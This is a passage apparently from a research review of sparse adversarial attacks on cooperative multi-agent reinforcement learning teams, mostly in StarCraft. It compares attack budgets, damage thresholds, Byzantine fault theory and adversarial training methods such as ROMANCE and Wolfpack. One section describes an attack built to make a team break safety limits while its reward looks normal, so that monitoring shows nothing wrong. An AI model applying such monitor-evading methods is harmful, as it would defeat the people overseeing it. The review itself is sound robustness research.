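| Trained attacker, 2022 | 8m | 1 | 1 | 19–26% | 2.4–3.3% | under 1% | Actions, white-box |
| Trained attacker, 2022 | 2s3z (Stalker) | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1.9% | under 1% | Actions, white-box |
| Trained attacker, 2022 | 1c3s5z (Colossus) | 1 | 1 | 9% | 1.0% | 0% | Actions, white-box |
| Trained attacker, 2022 | 1c3s5z (Stalker and Zealot) | up to 2 | 2 | 13–15% | 3.1% | 48% | Actions, white-box |
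| Trained attacker, 2022 | 25m | 1 | 1 | 65% | 2.6% | 69% | Actions, white-box |
| Trained attacker, 2022 | 25m | up to 3 | 3 | 6–10% | 0.9% | 44% | Actions, white-box |
| Trained attacker, 2022 | 25m | up to 5 | 5 | 6–7% | 1.3% | 16% | Actions, white-box |
| SKKA | 3m | 1 | 1 | 17% | 5.8% | 27% | Actions, white-box |
| SKKA | 2s3z | 1 | 1 | 12% | 2.5% | 61% | Actions, white-box |
| SKKA | 2s3z | 3 | 3 | 13% | 7.9% | 10% | Actions, white-box |
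| SKKA | 25m | 1 | 1 | 51% | 2.0% | 64% | Actions, white-box |
| SKKA | 25m | 5 | 5 | 23% | 4.7% | 3% | Actions, white-box |
| SKKA | 25m | 10 | 10 | 13% | 5.1% | 0% | Actions, white-box |
| AdapAM | 8m | 1 | up to 8 | 100% | 12.5% | 0% | Observations, black-box |
| AdapAM | 1c3s5z | 1 | up to 9 | 100% | 11.1% | 0% | Observations, black-box |
| AdapAM | bane_vs_bane | 1 | up to 24 | 100% | 4.2% | 22% | Observations, black-box |
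| AdapAM | 27m_vs_30m | 1 | up to 27 | 100% | 3.7% | 28% | Observations, black-box |

The table lists the budgets the attackers used, but smaller budgets might have had the same effect. Of the three attackers, only Hu and Zhang's was penalized for each strike. AdapAM's 11.1% on 1c3s5z comes from striking at every step, so it isn't evidence that a black-box attacker needs eleven times the budget of a white-box one.

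On the large maps, AdapAM did much more damage per agent-step than the single-Marine attacks. It attacked 3.7% of agent-steps on a team of 27 Marines and cut the win rate to 28%. The attacks on one fixed Marine out of 25 used 2% to 3% of agent-steps and cut the win rate to between 64% and 69%. AdapAM could switch to another Marine whenever the current one could do no more harm. But the team it attacked also faced 30 enemies, so the map may explain part of the difference.

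### Why the numbers do not line up

**Battle length distorts the agent-step share.** Longer battles shrank the share on 3m, and the distortion is larger on 8m. The learner that chose only the timing made 6.4 strikes, about as many as the full method, but its battles lasted 100 steps instead of 27, so its share was 0.8% compared with 2.4% to 3.3%. A similar distortion appears within SKKA's results on 25m. The attack on ten Marines used 40 agent-steps and the attack on five used 50, but the attack on ten has the larger share because its battles ended after 31 steps instead of 43.

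The Stalker on 2s3z is a more extreme case. The battles lasted 119.7 steps on average against a limit of 120, so nearly all of them must have run out of time, which counts as a defeat. The attacker succeeded by stalling, and because the battles were so long, its 11 strikes made up only 1.9% of agent-steps. Yang and colleagues' unattacked team finished the same map in about 45 steps. In a battle of that length, 11 strikes would make up 5% of agent-steps.

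**Studies count different things.** Hu and Zhang count only actions that differ from what the agent would have done. SKKA's budget covers every step of its window, including any in which a compromised unit was already dead. The Wolfpack attack by Lee and colleagues, which hits one agent and then the teammates who respond, counts steps and ignores how many agents it hits in each. If it launches $K_{WP}$ attacks per episode, each followed by $t_{WP}$ further steps against $m$ agents, then

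$$\text{attack steps} = K_{WP}(t_{WP}+1), \qquad \text{agent-steps} = K_{WP}(1 + m\,t_{WP})$$

With two attacks, three follow-up steps and four agents hit in each, the budget is 8 attack steps but 26 agent-steps.

**Forcing an agent's action has more effect than falsifying its observation**, because a false observation may not change what the agent does. Observation attacks also have a second budget, which limits how much of the observation they may change. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* hides seven teammates from one agent by setting 35 of its input numbers to zero. The table above counts one agent-step of that attack the same as one agent-step of a barely visible disturbance.

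Hu and Zhang trained each attacker five times, dropped the runs with the highest and lowest win rates, and reported the other three. An attacker would keep the best run, so the figures understate the threat from someone who can train five times. The figures also don't show how often training goes badly. The three remaining runs still vary widely in some cases. When three agents were compromised on bane_vs_bane, a battle between two armies of 24, the team won 27%, 41% and 45% of its battles in the three runs.

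The penalty $\lambda$ is also hard to interpret. On 25m, the attacker with five Marines lost 1 point for each of about 19 changed actions. The team still won 16% of its battles, and a victory is worth about 20 points on SMAC's usual scale, so the team earned at least 3 points on average. The attacker therefore scored about −22 or lower, when it would have scored about −20 by doing nothing. Either Hu and Zhang used a different reward scale to train the attacker, or the training stopped well short of the optimum. Either way, the measured number of strikes is a better guide to the budget than $\lambda$.

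**StarCraft battles are predictable.** *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained teams whose agents saw only the time step and their own identity number, so they could only repeat a learned sequence of actions. With MAPPO, a widely used training method, these blind teams did as well as normal ones on 1c3s5z, 2s3z, 3s5z and bane_vs_bane. Either MAPPO or another method, QMIX, found a good blind policy on 10 of the 14 maps. A network given only the time step also predicted QMIX's team value, with an error mostly between 5% and 10% of the average value.

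If a team can win using only the timestep to choose its actions, an attacker can probably time its sabotage the same way, as SKKA did with its fixed starting step on 2s3z. Hu and Zhang's attacker reads the compromised agent's observations and could adapt to them, but it may not have needed to on these maps. A strike changes what follows, so the later part of an attacked battle is less predictable than the start.

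SMACv2 removes much of this regularity. It draws new team compositions and starting positions for every episode and changes how far units can see and shoot. Attacking at a fixed moment should work much less well there, which would raise the budget an attack like SKKA needs. But Ellis and colleagues found that leading training methods struggled on many of the new battles, and weaker teams have a smaller margin for error, which would lower it. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

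The closest published test comes from *Constrained Black-Box Attacks*, which targets subsets of the agents in StarCraft and other games, including three SMACv2 battles with five units on each side. However, it disturbs the targeted agents' observations at every step. Its observation-based attack stayed strong when it targeted at least half of the agents, a far larger budget than any in the table.

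**A small share does not guarantee a hidden attack.** Yang and colleagues measure concealment by the agent-step share. Chen and colleagues ran a detector that looks for abnormal actions and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. On 8m, three of their attacks each hit one Marine at every step, a share of 12.5%, but they were not equally easy to detect. The detector scored 0.59 against AdapAM, 0.69 against the attack on a fixed Marine's observations and 0.77 against the attack that controlled a fixed Marine's actions.

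### Budgets outside StarCraft

Few studies outside StarCraft have limited both the steps and the agents attacked. Standen and colleagues did so in a traffic experiment, where attacking one of up to 20 cars at a quarter of the steps lowered the reward from −28 to −170. When all 20 cars are present, this amounts to 1.25% of agent-steps. That share is similar to Hu and Zhang's on 25m, although the traffic attack is much less sparse in time.

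In the landmark-covering task, SKKA's attack on one agent used 13% of agent-steps and lowered the reward only from −1.51 to −1.68. Attacking a random agent at random steps lowered it to −1.56. An agent pushed off course in this task can walk back once the attack ends, so attacks in StarCraft probably need so few agent-steps partly because losses there are permanent.

Some attacks do serious damage that would not show up in a win rate or a reward. In cooperative foraging games, where agents collect food on a grid, the observation-based attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* lengthened episodes by up to 285% at the largest disturbance. The agents may still collect all the food, but they take much longer and use more energy.

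In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attack teams trained to stay within safety limits while pursuing their task. Their attacker tries to make the team break those limits without lowering its reward, so that anyone monitoring the reward sees nothing wrong. It compromises a random subset of agents and alters their observations at every step.

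The attack allows for the remaining teammates' efforts to compensate. At each step, it picks target actions $a_M$ for all the compromised agents together:

$$a_M^{\star} = \arg\max_{a_M}\ \min_{v}\ Q\big(s,\ a_M,\ a_U + v\big), \qquad \lVert v^j\rVert \le \alpha\sigma^j$$

In the safety version of the attack, $Q$ is a learned estimate of the future cost of unsafe behaviour. The remaining teammates' normal actions are $a_U$, and $v$ is the adjustment they could make to reduce that cost. The limit on each teammate's adjustment is proportional to $\sigma^j$, the usual spread of its actions. The attacker thus looks for actions that stay dangerous even after the teammates' best available response, then searches for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that push those agents towards the dangerous actions.

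Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the safety cost can rise. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the observation changes and roughly with the square of the number of compromised agents. They take this to suggest that an attacker may gain more by compromising more agents than by disturbing the same ones more strongly. The real damage may be far below the limit, so the limit can't establish this, but the results on 25m are consistent with it.

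Across Zhu and colleagues' tests, their attack raised the safety cost more than the other observation attacks they compared, while the task reward stayed near normal. Most of the StarCraft studies judge attackers by team reward, and by that measure this attack would look like a failure. An attack may therefore make a team unsafe even when its budget is too small to make the team lose.

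## Does damage grow smoothly or abruptly as more agents are compromised?

On 25m, an attack on one Marine left the team winning 69% of its battles, and an attack on five left it winning 16%. Those results are consistent with a steady decline, in which the win rate falls about 13 points with each extra Marine. They are equally consistent with an abrupt one, in which the team copes with three compromised Marines and collapses at the fourth. The attacks also used different numbers of strikes, so their results can't be treated as points on one curve.

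If damage grows smoothly, each extra compromised agent reduces performance by about as much as the last, so operators can see the decline and respond. If it grows abruptly, a team close to the tipping point can look healthy until one or two more agents are compromised. It is hard to tell which pattern a team follows, because the same team can decline smoothly by one measure and abruptly by another.

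### A toy battle

For example, suppose 25 Marines fight 25 enemies, and each side's strength grows with the square of its number of working members. This is Lanchester's square law, an old rule of thumb from military theory. The reasoning is that a side with twice as many shooters deals twice the damage, and each of its members draws half as much fire. Compromised Marines contribute nothing, and the others shoot 30% better than the enemy, so $n$ working Marines have a strength of $1.3n^2$ against the enemy's $25^2 = 625$.

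| Compromised | Team strength | Margin over 625 | Enemies killed | Win rate, little luck | Win rate, much luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 812.5 | +187.5 | 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 1 | 748.8 | +123.8 | 25 | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | 687.7 | +62.7 | 25 | 85% | 66% |
| 3 | 629.2 | +4.2 | 25 | 53% | 51% |
| 4 | 573.3 | −51.7 | 18 | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | 520.0 | −105.0 | 15 | 4% | 24% |
| 6 | 469.3 | −155.7 | 13 | under 1% | 15% |

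The margin shrinks by about 60 with each additional compromised Marine, including the fourth. If chance played no part, though, the team would win every battle with three compromised Marines and lose every battle with four.

The number of enemies killed follows a third pattern, staying level and then dropping. The Marines kill all 25 enemies as long as they win, but only 18 with four Marines compromised, 15 with five and 13 with six. Under the square law, the difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant throughout the fight, so with four compromised the enemy finishes with a strength of 51.7, or about seven soldiers. Team reward in StarCraft depends mostly on damage and kills, so it can follow the same pattern.

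The last two columns add luck, as a random amount with a standard deviation of 60 or 150 points of margin. At 60, compromising the third and fourth Marines lowers the win rate by more than 30 percentage points each, but at 150 no Marine lowers it by more than about 15. A steep fall in the win rate can therefore occur simply because the battles are predictable, as they are on the standard StarCraft maps.

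In this model, a team of any size starts to lose once about 12% of its members stop working. A team of 25 Marines crosses that threshold when the fourth Marine stops working, a team of 144 agents at the eighteenth, and a team of eight at the first. Small teams look fragile partly because each member is a larger share of the team. The model assumes that compromised agents merely stop helping. If they also hinder their teammates, fewer of them are enough to make the team lose.

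### One, two or three compromised agents

The SKKA experiments on 2s3z come close to isolating the effect of the number of compromised agents, because Yang and colleagues kept the attack window at seven steps and changed only that number. The team's win rate fell from about 98% to 61%, 24% and 10% as they compromised one, two and three agents. The first two agents each lowered the win rate by 37 points, and the third lowered it by 14. By then the team had few wins left to lose, so the smaller third drop is weak evidence that the third agent mattered less.

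Zhou and Liu's attack, which picks agents by an evolutionary search, compromised one agent and then two on each of four maps. On the three mixed maps, the team lost 45 to 58 points with the first compromised agent and another 29 to 42 with the second. On 8m, it lost 13 points with the first Marine and another 55 with the second, which looks much more like a tipping point.

Part of that jump comes from the search's poor result with one Marine. The strongest attack on randomly chosen Marines did better there, causing 20 points of damage with the first Marine and another 35 with the second. The second Marine still added more damage than the first, as one would expect of identical soldiers with a little strength to spare. On a mixed team, an attacker who finds the most valuable unit first should usually gain less from the next one.

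### Three counts in a large team

The shape of the damage curve is easier to see in larger teams. Li and colleagues, who search for the most damaging set of agents in teams of up to 400, tested three numbers of compromised agents for each team size. In Battle, a grid game between two equal armies, they compromised an eighth, a quarter and a half of the team. The table below shows the reward lost per additional compromised agent between one count and the next.

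| Team | How the attacker chose agents | Loss per agent, an eighth to a quarter | Loss per agent, a quarter to a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | Random | 27 | 57 |
| 144 | Greedy selector | 29 | 74 |
| 144 | Learned selector | 23 | 81 |
| 64 | Random | 25 | 16 |
| 64 | Greedy selector | 27 | 18 |
| 64 | Learned selector | 25 | 63 |

With 144 agents, the loss per agent at least roughly doubles in the second interval, as it does for the four other selection methods that Li and colleagues tested. With 64 agents, the loss per agent falls in that interval for every method except the learned selector. That exception depends on a single suspiciously low reward, −929.88 with 32 compromised agents.

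The entry doesn't fit Li and colleagues' tests of partial control. When the attacker supplied 70% of each compromised agent's behaviour in the same battle, the learned selector's reward was 55, only 19 below the greedy selector's 74. At full control the gap is 715. One wrong digit could explain the discrepancy. A reward of −229.88 would be just below the greedy selector's −214, and the loss per agent would fall from 25 to 19, as it does for the other methods.

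It could also be real, for a reason that affects the whole table. In Battle's usual scoring, an agent earns 5 points for a kill and 0.2 for a hit, and loses 0.005 per step and 0.1 for each attack on an empty square. If 144 agents survived all 400 steps and achieved nothing, they would lose 288 points to the step penalty and perhaps another hundred to enemy hits. Losing the battle therefore can't explain the rewards with 72 compromised agents, which range from −1,809 to −2,838.

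Wasted attacks can produce losses this large. If 72 compromised agents attacked empty squares on every one of 400 steps, they would lose 2,880 points. With 32 compromised agents, the loss could be up to 1,280 points, enough to produce a score of −930. If compromised agents' penalties count towards the team's total, the attackers on the larger team, and the learned selector's attackers on the smaller one, may have found an easy way to run up penalties. In that case, the accelerating damage with 144 agents reflects a scoring rule more than a collapse of teamwork.

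The partial-control tests in the larger battle add to that suspicion. With 72 of 144 agents compromised throughout, the learned selector's reward was −152 at 30% control, −244 at 50%, −406 at 70% and −2,838 at full control. The drop from 70% to full control was about fifteen times the drop from 50% to 70%, even though the number of compromised agents stayed the same.

Even if the scores were exact, three counts couldn't locate a tipping point. When the compromised agents were chosen at random from a team of 144, the reward fell by 480 between 18 and 36 compromised agents and by 2,059 between 36 and 72. The loss per agent could have risen steadily, or it could have stayed at 27 apart from a single drop of about 1,100 points at any number from 37 to 72. Telling these apart would require testing many counts in between. The damage from the first 18 agents is also unknown, because the table of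 results has no score for an unattacked team. Teams with 18 randomly chosen compromised agents scored 731, and killing all 144 enemies is worth 720 before hits and penalties, so those teams probably still destroyed most of the enemy army.

The formula that Li and colleagues use to choose agents can't settle the shape either, since it always gives a smooth curve. It assigns each fully compromised agent a penalty of $1 + 2\xi$ and every other agent a penalty of $\xi$, where $\xi$ is the compromised share of the team. If all agents have Q-values of the same size, the average penalty per step is

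$$\xi(1 + 2\xi) + (1 - \xi)\,\xi = 2\xi + \xi^2$$

By this formula, each agent added as the compromised share of the team rises from a quarter to a half should do about 16% more damage than each one added as it rises from an eighth to a quarter. When the compromised agents were chosen at random, the measured difference was 114% more damage with 144 agents and 38% less with 64. Zhu and colleagues' upper limit on safety costs also grows smoothly, roughly with the square of the number of compromised agents, but the actual costs could still jump suddenly below it.

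### Scores that move the wrong way

The other two tasks in the study show no usable trend. In Taxi, the team earns reward for keeping a good ratio of free cabs to demand in each zone of the city, so a lower reward should mean more damage. But the reward rose from 34 to 110 to 617 as the number of randomly compromised cabs increased from 4 to 16 to 36 out of 50. Some setting or scoring rule probably differs between these results, and Li and colleagues don't explain the rise.

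Comparisons at a fixed number of compromised agents avoid that problem. With 25 of 50 cabs compromised by the learned selector, the reward was 453 at 30% control, 407 at 50%, 352 at 70% and 300 at full control. This decline is close to linear, very unlike the sharp drop in Battle. A cab that behaves badly half the time probably does about half the harm of one that always does, since each zone's balance of cabs and riders can recover.

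In Vicsek, the task with the rule-based flock, Li and colleagues mark higher scores as more damaging but don't define the score. In a flock of 100 with randomly chosen compromised members, the score rose from −227 with 20 compromised to −160 with 35 and −97 with 50, a steady rise of about 4 points per additional compromised member. In a flock of 400, the rise per additional member halved from 6.7 to 3.1 points as more were compromised. If the score adds up a penalty over the members still flying normally, it would move towards zero simply because fewer of them remain.

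### Separating lost work from harm to others

Even a well-defined team reward mixes two kinds of damage, the compromised agents' own lost output and their interference with the other agents. Suppose eight workers each finish one job and an attacker compromises four of them. If the other four carry on undisturbed, output halves, and it falls linearly as the attacker adds agents. Any further loss comes from interference, where a tipping point would be most worrying.

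Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the second kind of damage by itself in a simulated factory, a five-by-five grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Each agent enters on the left with four tasks, visits the machines that can do them and leaves on the right. Agents can pass one another only at certain hubs, so they have to keep out of each other's way. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

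Phan and colleagues scored a team by the share of its uncompromised agents that finished all their tasks and got out. They argued that total reward would be misleading because a team with fewer productive agents earns less even when its members cope perfectly. They trained compromised agents to obstruct the others and had them make up 25%, 50% or 75% of teams of four and eight. Each test paired 50 randomly drawn teams with 50 sets of attackers for 100 episodes each.

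In QMIX teams that had trained only with cooperative teammates, the uncompromised agents' completion rate stayed above 50% when up to half of the team was compromised (two agents out of four, for example). When three-quarters of the team was compromised, the rate was never above 50%.

That is a useful result about tolerance, since half a team is a large share to be compromised, but it doesn't show whether the decline is smooth or abrupt. Completion rates of 95%, 90%, 85% and 10% would fit the findings, and so would 95%, 75%, 55% and 45%. Each agent is also a quarter of a four-agent team, so a finer test needs a bigger team.

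Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) later tested bigger teams in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, with 4 and 16 agents in the factory and 4 and 8 in a hunting game where predators chase prey on a grid. They compromised a quarter, half or three quarters of each team, using ten separately trained sets of attackers for each share.

Phan and colleagues found that factory teams trained only to cooperate did especially badly with 16 agents compared with 4, although engineers often expect a bigger team to cope better because more members can fill in. They judged each team by its lowest score in any test. Some of those tests made half of the teammates unfamiliar but cooperative, so the lowest score doesn't show how many compromised agents caused the harm. Compromising a quarter of the team also means four saboteurs with 16 agents but only one with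 4, and four can block several routes together.

All the agents enter the factory by a path too narrow for two, so one compromised agent that stops there can block everyone behind it. When a task has a bottleneck like this, damage can jump with the first compromised agent, and that agent's position matters far more than the number compromised. Adding a second entrance would change how damage grows, even with the same agents.

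The hunting game has another kind of threshold. A predator catches prey by moving onto its square while at least one other predator is within sight. Two working predators can hunt as a pair, but if only one is left, it can catch prey only when a compromised predator happens to be within sight. Any job that needs a minimum number of agents has such a threshold, and the team loses the job all at once when too few working agents remain. A large team with many such jobs would lose them at different times, so its total output could still decline smoothly.

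Another way to isolate interference is to keep all the team's members and add outsiders. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues do this in StarCraft battles and driving simulations, adding agents that belong to neither side and affect the team only through the space they share with it. On the four StarCraft maps in their main test, the attacks cut win rates by 87% to 96%.

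Peng and colleagues also varied the number of outsiders on three maps of increasing difficulty. Several outsiders working together did much more harm than one on every map. They report that adding more helps the attack "to some extent", which suggests that the benefit levels off rather than jumping at a tipping point. They also advise against using too many, because a large group of idle outsiders is easier to notice. These results aren't directly comparable with attacks on team members, because an outsider adds an obstacle without removing a fighter.

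Their criticism of earlier work does apply to those curves. They argue that when an attacker takes over a team member, it is unclear whether the team fails because of the attacker's skill or because it has lost an ally. In their own experiments, making one team member act at random raised the failure rate severely. A fair test of interference would therefore compare each number of trained saboteurs with the same number of agents that do nothing. Parallel curves would mean that the saboteurs add a fixed amount of harm, while a sudden separation would mean that they can do something that works only in sufficient numbers.

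### Where theory predicts a threshold

Researchers in some neighbouring fields have proved that thresholds exist. The best-known example is the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. A group of generals must agree on a plan by sending messages, but some of them are traitors who may send anything to anyone. With $f$ traitors, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if the group has more than $3f$ members.

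The case of three generals shows why. Suppose the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that his order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, because he receives the same messages either way. With a fourth general, he has another report to compare. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, the limit disappears, because a lieutenant can then show the order he received.

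By this rule, a team of 25 could tolerate 8 traitors, a team of 64 could tolerate 21 and a team of 144 could tolerate 47. The rule shouldn't be used to explain why losses in Li and colleagues' larger battle accelerated between a quarter and a half of the team, even though the limits for 64 and 144 agents are in that range. The soldiers in Battle don't exchange messages or vote on a plan, and in the smaller battle the loss per agent mostly decreased over the same range.

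The bound also applies to the best possible procedure for reaching agreement, and trained teams don't follow any such procedure. In theory, a team of nine can tolerate two traitors, but a nine-agent QMIX team on 1c3s5z lost every battle when an attacker changed about four of the Colossus's actions. Even if the other eight units had agreed perfectly on a plan, they would have been too weak to win without the Colossus.

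Teams whose agents communicate more closely resemble the Byzantine generals. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) studies teams with several malicious agents that send false messages but otherwise act normally. It uses "Byzantine" to mean that no one knows which agents are malicious. These attackers are weaker than Lamport's traitors in two ways. They don't cooperate with one another, in order to stay hidden. Each also sends a single altered message through the team's shared communication system, so it can't tell different teammates different things, which is what confused the three generals. When everyone is sure to receive the same message from each sender, an honest majority can be enough for agreement. A learned team might fail with far fewer malicious agents, because its members haven't learned to take a majority vote.

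A second body of theory deals with agents who can talk only to their neighbours and must agree on a common number, such as a meeting time or an average temperature. The standard defence is for each agent to ignore the $F$ highest values it receives above its own and the $F$ lowest below its own, then average the rest. This works if no agent has more than $F$ compromised neighbours and the network is well enough connected, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $2F+1$ or more neighbours outside that group.

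This differs from ordinary connectedness. For example, suppose there are two groups of five agents, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. An attacker would have to remove at least five agents to split this network. Suppose also that the first group starts at 0, the second starts at 10, and every agent guards against one liar. Each member of the first group receives four zeros and a ten, discards the ten and stays at 0. The second group stays at 10 for the same reason, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is lying.

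These conditions fit teams that learn together without a central trainer. In Figura, Lin and Liu (2021), *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, each agent receives its own reward and passes its estimates of the team's average reward and future value to its neighbours. Attackers try to corrupt the learning, and the agents need to agree on these estimates, so the number of compromised neighbours and the pattern of links matter directly. Most of the attacks described so far begin after training, when the agents no longer share estimates, so the conditions don't apply unless the task itself requires agreement.

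The third kind of threshold comes from the study of social conventions. In an experiment published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a picture, paying them a small amount for matching a partner. The groups included some people who always insisted on a different name. When these people made up about a quarter of the group or more, the whole group switched to their name, but smaller minorities failed. The change was abrupt because every person who switched gave the others one more reason to switch.

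A trained team has no such feedback if its members have stopped learning, since they can't pick up a compromised teammate's habits. They can still react to them. The mean-field agents in Li and colleagues' large teams respond to the team's average behaviour, and the compromised agents count towards that average. A simple model, again invented, shows what this could do. Let the compromised share $\xi$ push the average away from normal, and let every other agent copy a fraction $g$ of whatever shift $m$ it sees. Then

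$$m = \xi + (1-\xi)\,g\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\xi}{1 - (1-\xi)\,g}$$

If nobody copies ($g = 0$), the shift equals the share of agents compromised. If the agents copy 80% of what they see, compromising an eighth of the team produces a shift of 42%, a quarter produces 63% and half produces 83%. The first few compromised agents do most of the damage and each later one adds less, so strong copying makes the team fragile but doesn't create a tipping point.

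A tipping point requires agents that change their behavior abruptly once the team's average action shifts past some threshold. Suppose they ignore any shift of up to 30% and copy the crowd completely beyond that. Compromising 30% of the team then moves the average by 30%, but compromising 31% moves it all the way. Agents that share one network and see the same average are likely to have nearly the same threshold, which would make a sudden collapse more likely. Agents with different training or different observations would have different thresholds, so the damage would grow more gradually. This could be tested on a trained team without an attacker by feeding the agents false averages in small increments and measuring how their actions change.

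## Can a team be trained to withstand sparse attacks?

Training can make a team harder to defeat with a sparse attack. In the most direct test, on the five-agent map 2s3z, an attacker had to change about twice as many actions to lower the win rate of a team trained against attackers as to lower an ordinary team's win rate to the same level. But the attackers in that test had never trained against the hardened team, and hardened teams have done much worse against kinds of attack they didn't train on.

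### How teammates compensate

Ordinary training gives agents little practice at compensating for a teammate that acts badly. Apart from random exploratory moves, teammates always act as well as they can, so the team rarely reaches the situations an attack creates. A team that trains against attackers reaches those situations often and can learn how to respond.

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of agents compensating for an attacked teammate. Both are from the map MMM, where each side has seven Marines, two Marauders (heavier infantry) and a Medivac, which heals the others. When an attacker draws a Marauder away from the group, the ordinary team keeps advancing without it and takes heavy losses, while the hardened team falls back and waits for it to rejoin. When an attacker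 stops the Medivac from healing, the hardened team's healthy soldiers step in front of a dying Marine until the Medivac can reach it. The researchers selected the replays these examples come from, so they don't measure how often agents compensate.

Zhu and colleagues, whose attack on safety limits anticipates the teammates' adjustments, prove that a compensating adjustment exists under certain conditions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted safety cost with respect to the teammates' actions, meaning how fast the cost changes as they adjust. If the compromised agents raise the cost by a small amount $\Delta$, the teammates can cancel the increase with, for example, the adjustment

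$$v = -\frac{\Delta}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g, \qquad \text{since} \quad g \cdot v = -\Delta$$

The proof assumes that $g$ isn't zero, meaning that the teammates can affect the cost, and it holds only for small changes. It doesn't show that agents with a partial view of the world would find the right adjustment.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues give weak evidence that agents compensate when a teammate is attacked. In a driving task with six cars at an intersection, the other cars' actions changed more from step to step when the safety cost was high. The researchers take this as a sign of compensation, but cars in danger might swerve anyway. The attack worked best under the assumption that teammates would adjust their actions by at most 4% to 6% of the usual spread, so any compensation was probably slight. None of these teams had trained against attackers.

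### ROMANCE: practising against a limited attacker

Yuan and colleagues' training method, ROMANCE, uses attackers that may change at most $K$ actions per episode. At each step, an attacker either waits or forces one agent to take its lowest-valued action. The attacker observes the full state and the number of changes it has left.

Attacking a team that has stopped learning is an ordinary decision process. Yuan and colleagues prove that if the attacker stays fixed, the team likewise faces an ordinary cooperative task, in which some of its chosen actions don't take effect. Standard learning methods therefore work for both the attacker and the team, and the two can train in turn.

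Left to themselves, attackers tend to spend the whole budget at the start of the battle. Yuan and colleagues counter this by giving them a built-in preference for waiting. With $k$ changes left in state $s$, the probability of choosing option $x$ (waiting, or striking a particular agent) is

$$v(x \mid s,k) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,k,x)/\lambda\big)$$

where $Q$ is the attacker's own estimate of its future reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference. The weight $p(x)$ is $1-\delta$ for waiting and $\delta/n$ for each of the $n$ agents, with $\delta$ small. Striking a given agent becomes likelier than waiting only when its Q-value is higher by at least $\lambda \ln\big(n(1-\delta)/\delta\big)$. With eight agents and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about $4.3\lambda$.

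A team that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that attacker, and a team that always trains against the latest ones may forget how to handle earlier ones. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of attackers and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks several attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage.
2. It trains them against the current team, rewarding them both for damage and for choosing different targets from one another.
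3. It adds each updated attacker to the archive if its behaviour differs enough from that of its closest match. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the oldest attacker drops out.
4. It trains the team against the selected attackers.

The table gives win rates for ordinary QMIX teams, teams trained with random attacks, and ROMANCE teams. The attackers came from separate runs of the same method.

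| Map | Changed actions ($K$) | Ordinary, no attack | ROMANCE, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Random training, attacked | ROMANCE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 98% | 96% | 21% | 66% | 90% |
| 8m | 5 | 98% | 94% | 43% | 56% | 86% |
| 1c3s5z | 6 | 89% | 94% | 35% | 43% | 67% |
| 2s3z | 8 | 93% | 98% | 27% | 48% | 82% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 98% | 98% | 31% | 54% | 91% |
| MMM | 8 | 96% | 97% | 38% | 53% | 84% |

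ROMANCE lowered performance only slightly when no one attacked, and it raised the win rate under attack by 32 to 69 percentage points. Even training against random interference helped on every map. RAP, an older method that trains against several attackers but keeps no archive, nearly matched ROMANCE on 3m and 8m but fell 9 to 25 points behind on the other four maps.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the attackers' budget on 2s3z, where the ROMANCE team had trained against eight changes per episode.

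| Changed actions | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 59% | 42% | 27% | 17% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| ROMANCE team | 90% | 86% | 82% | 75% | 67% | 57% | 49% | 42% |

An attacker needed seven changes to cut the ordinary team's win rate to 42%, and fourteen to do the same to the ROMANCE team. Cutting the win rate to a little under 60% took six changes against the ordinary team and eleven against the ROMANCE team. Once attackers exceeded the budget the ROMANCE team had trained against, its win rate fell gradually, by 7 to 9 points for each extra change up to twelve. Fourteen changes are still only about 6% of agent-steps in a 45-step battle, so the attack remains sparse even with twice the budget.

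These attackers were not the strongest available. On 3m, the ordinary team still won 21% of its battles after four changes, whereas the team facing Hu and Zhang's attacker, which had trained against that team, won none. On 1c3s5z, the ordinary team still won 35% after six changes, whereas Hu and Zhang's attacker needed only about four changes to the Colossus to reduce its team's wins to zero. The teams differ between the papers, but training against the target probably explains part of the gap. A fair test of hardening would freeze the ROMANCE team and train a new attacker against it, which Yuan and colleagues' tests don't do.

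### Wolfpack: attacking the compensation

A ROMANCE attacker strikes one agent at a time, so the remaining teammates are free to cover for it. Lee and colleagues built the Wolfpack attack to stop them:

1. A planner chooses the moment to begin.
2. The attacker strikes one agent at random.
3. It estimates which $m$ teammates would change their behaviour most in response.
4. It strikes those teammates at each of the next $t_{WP}$ steps, while the first agent is free to act again.

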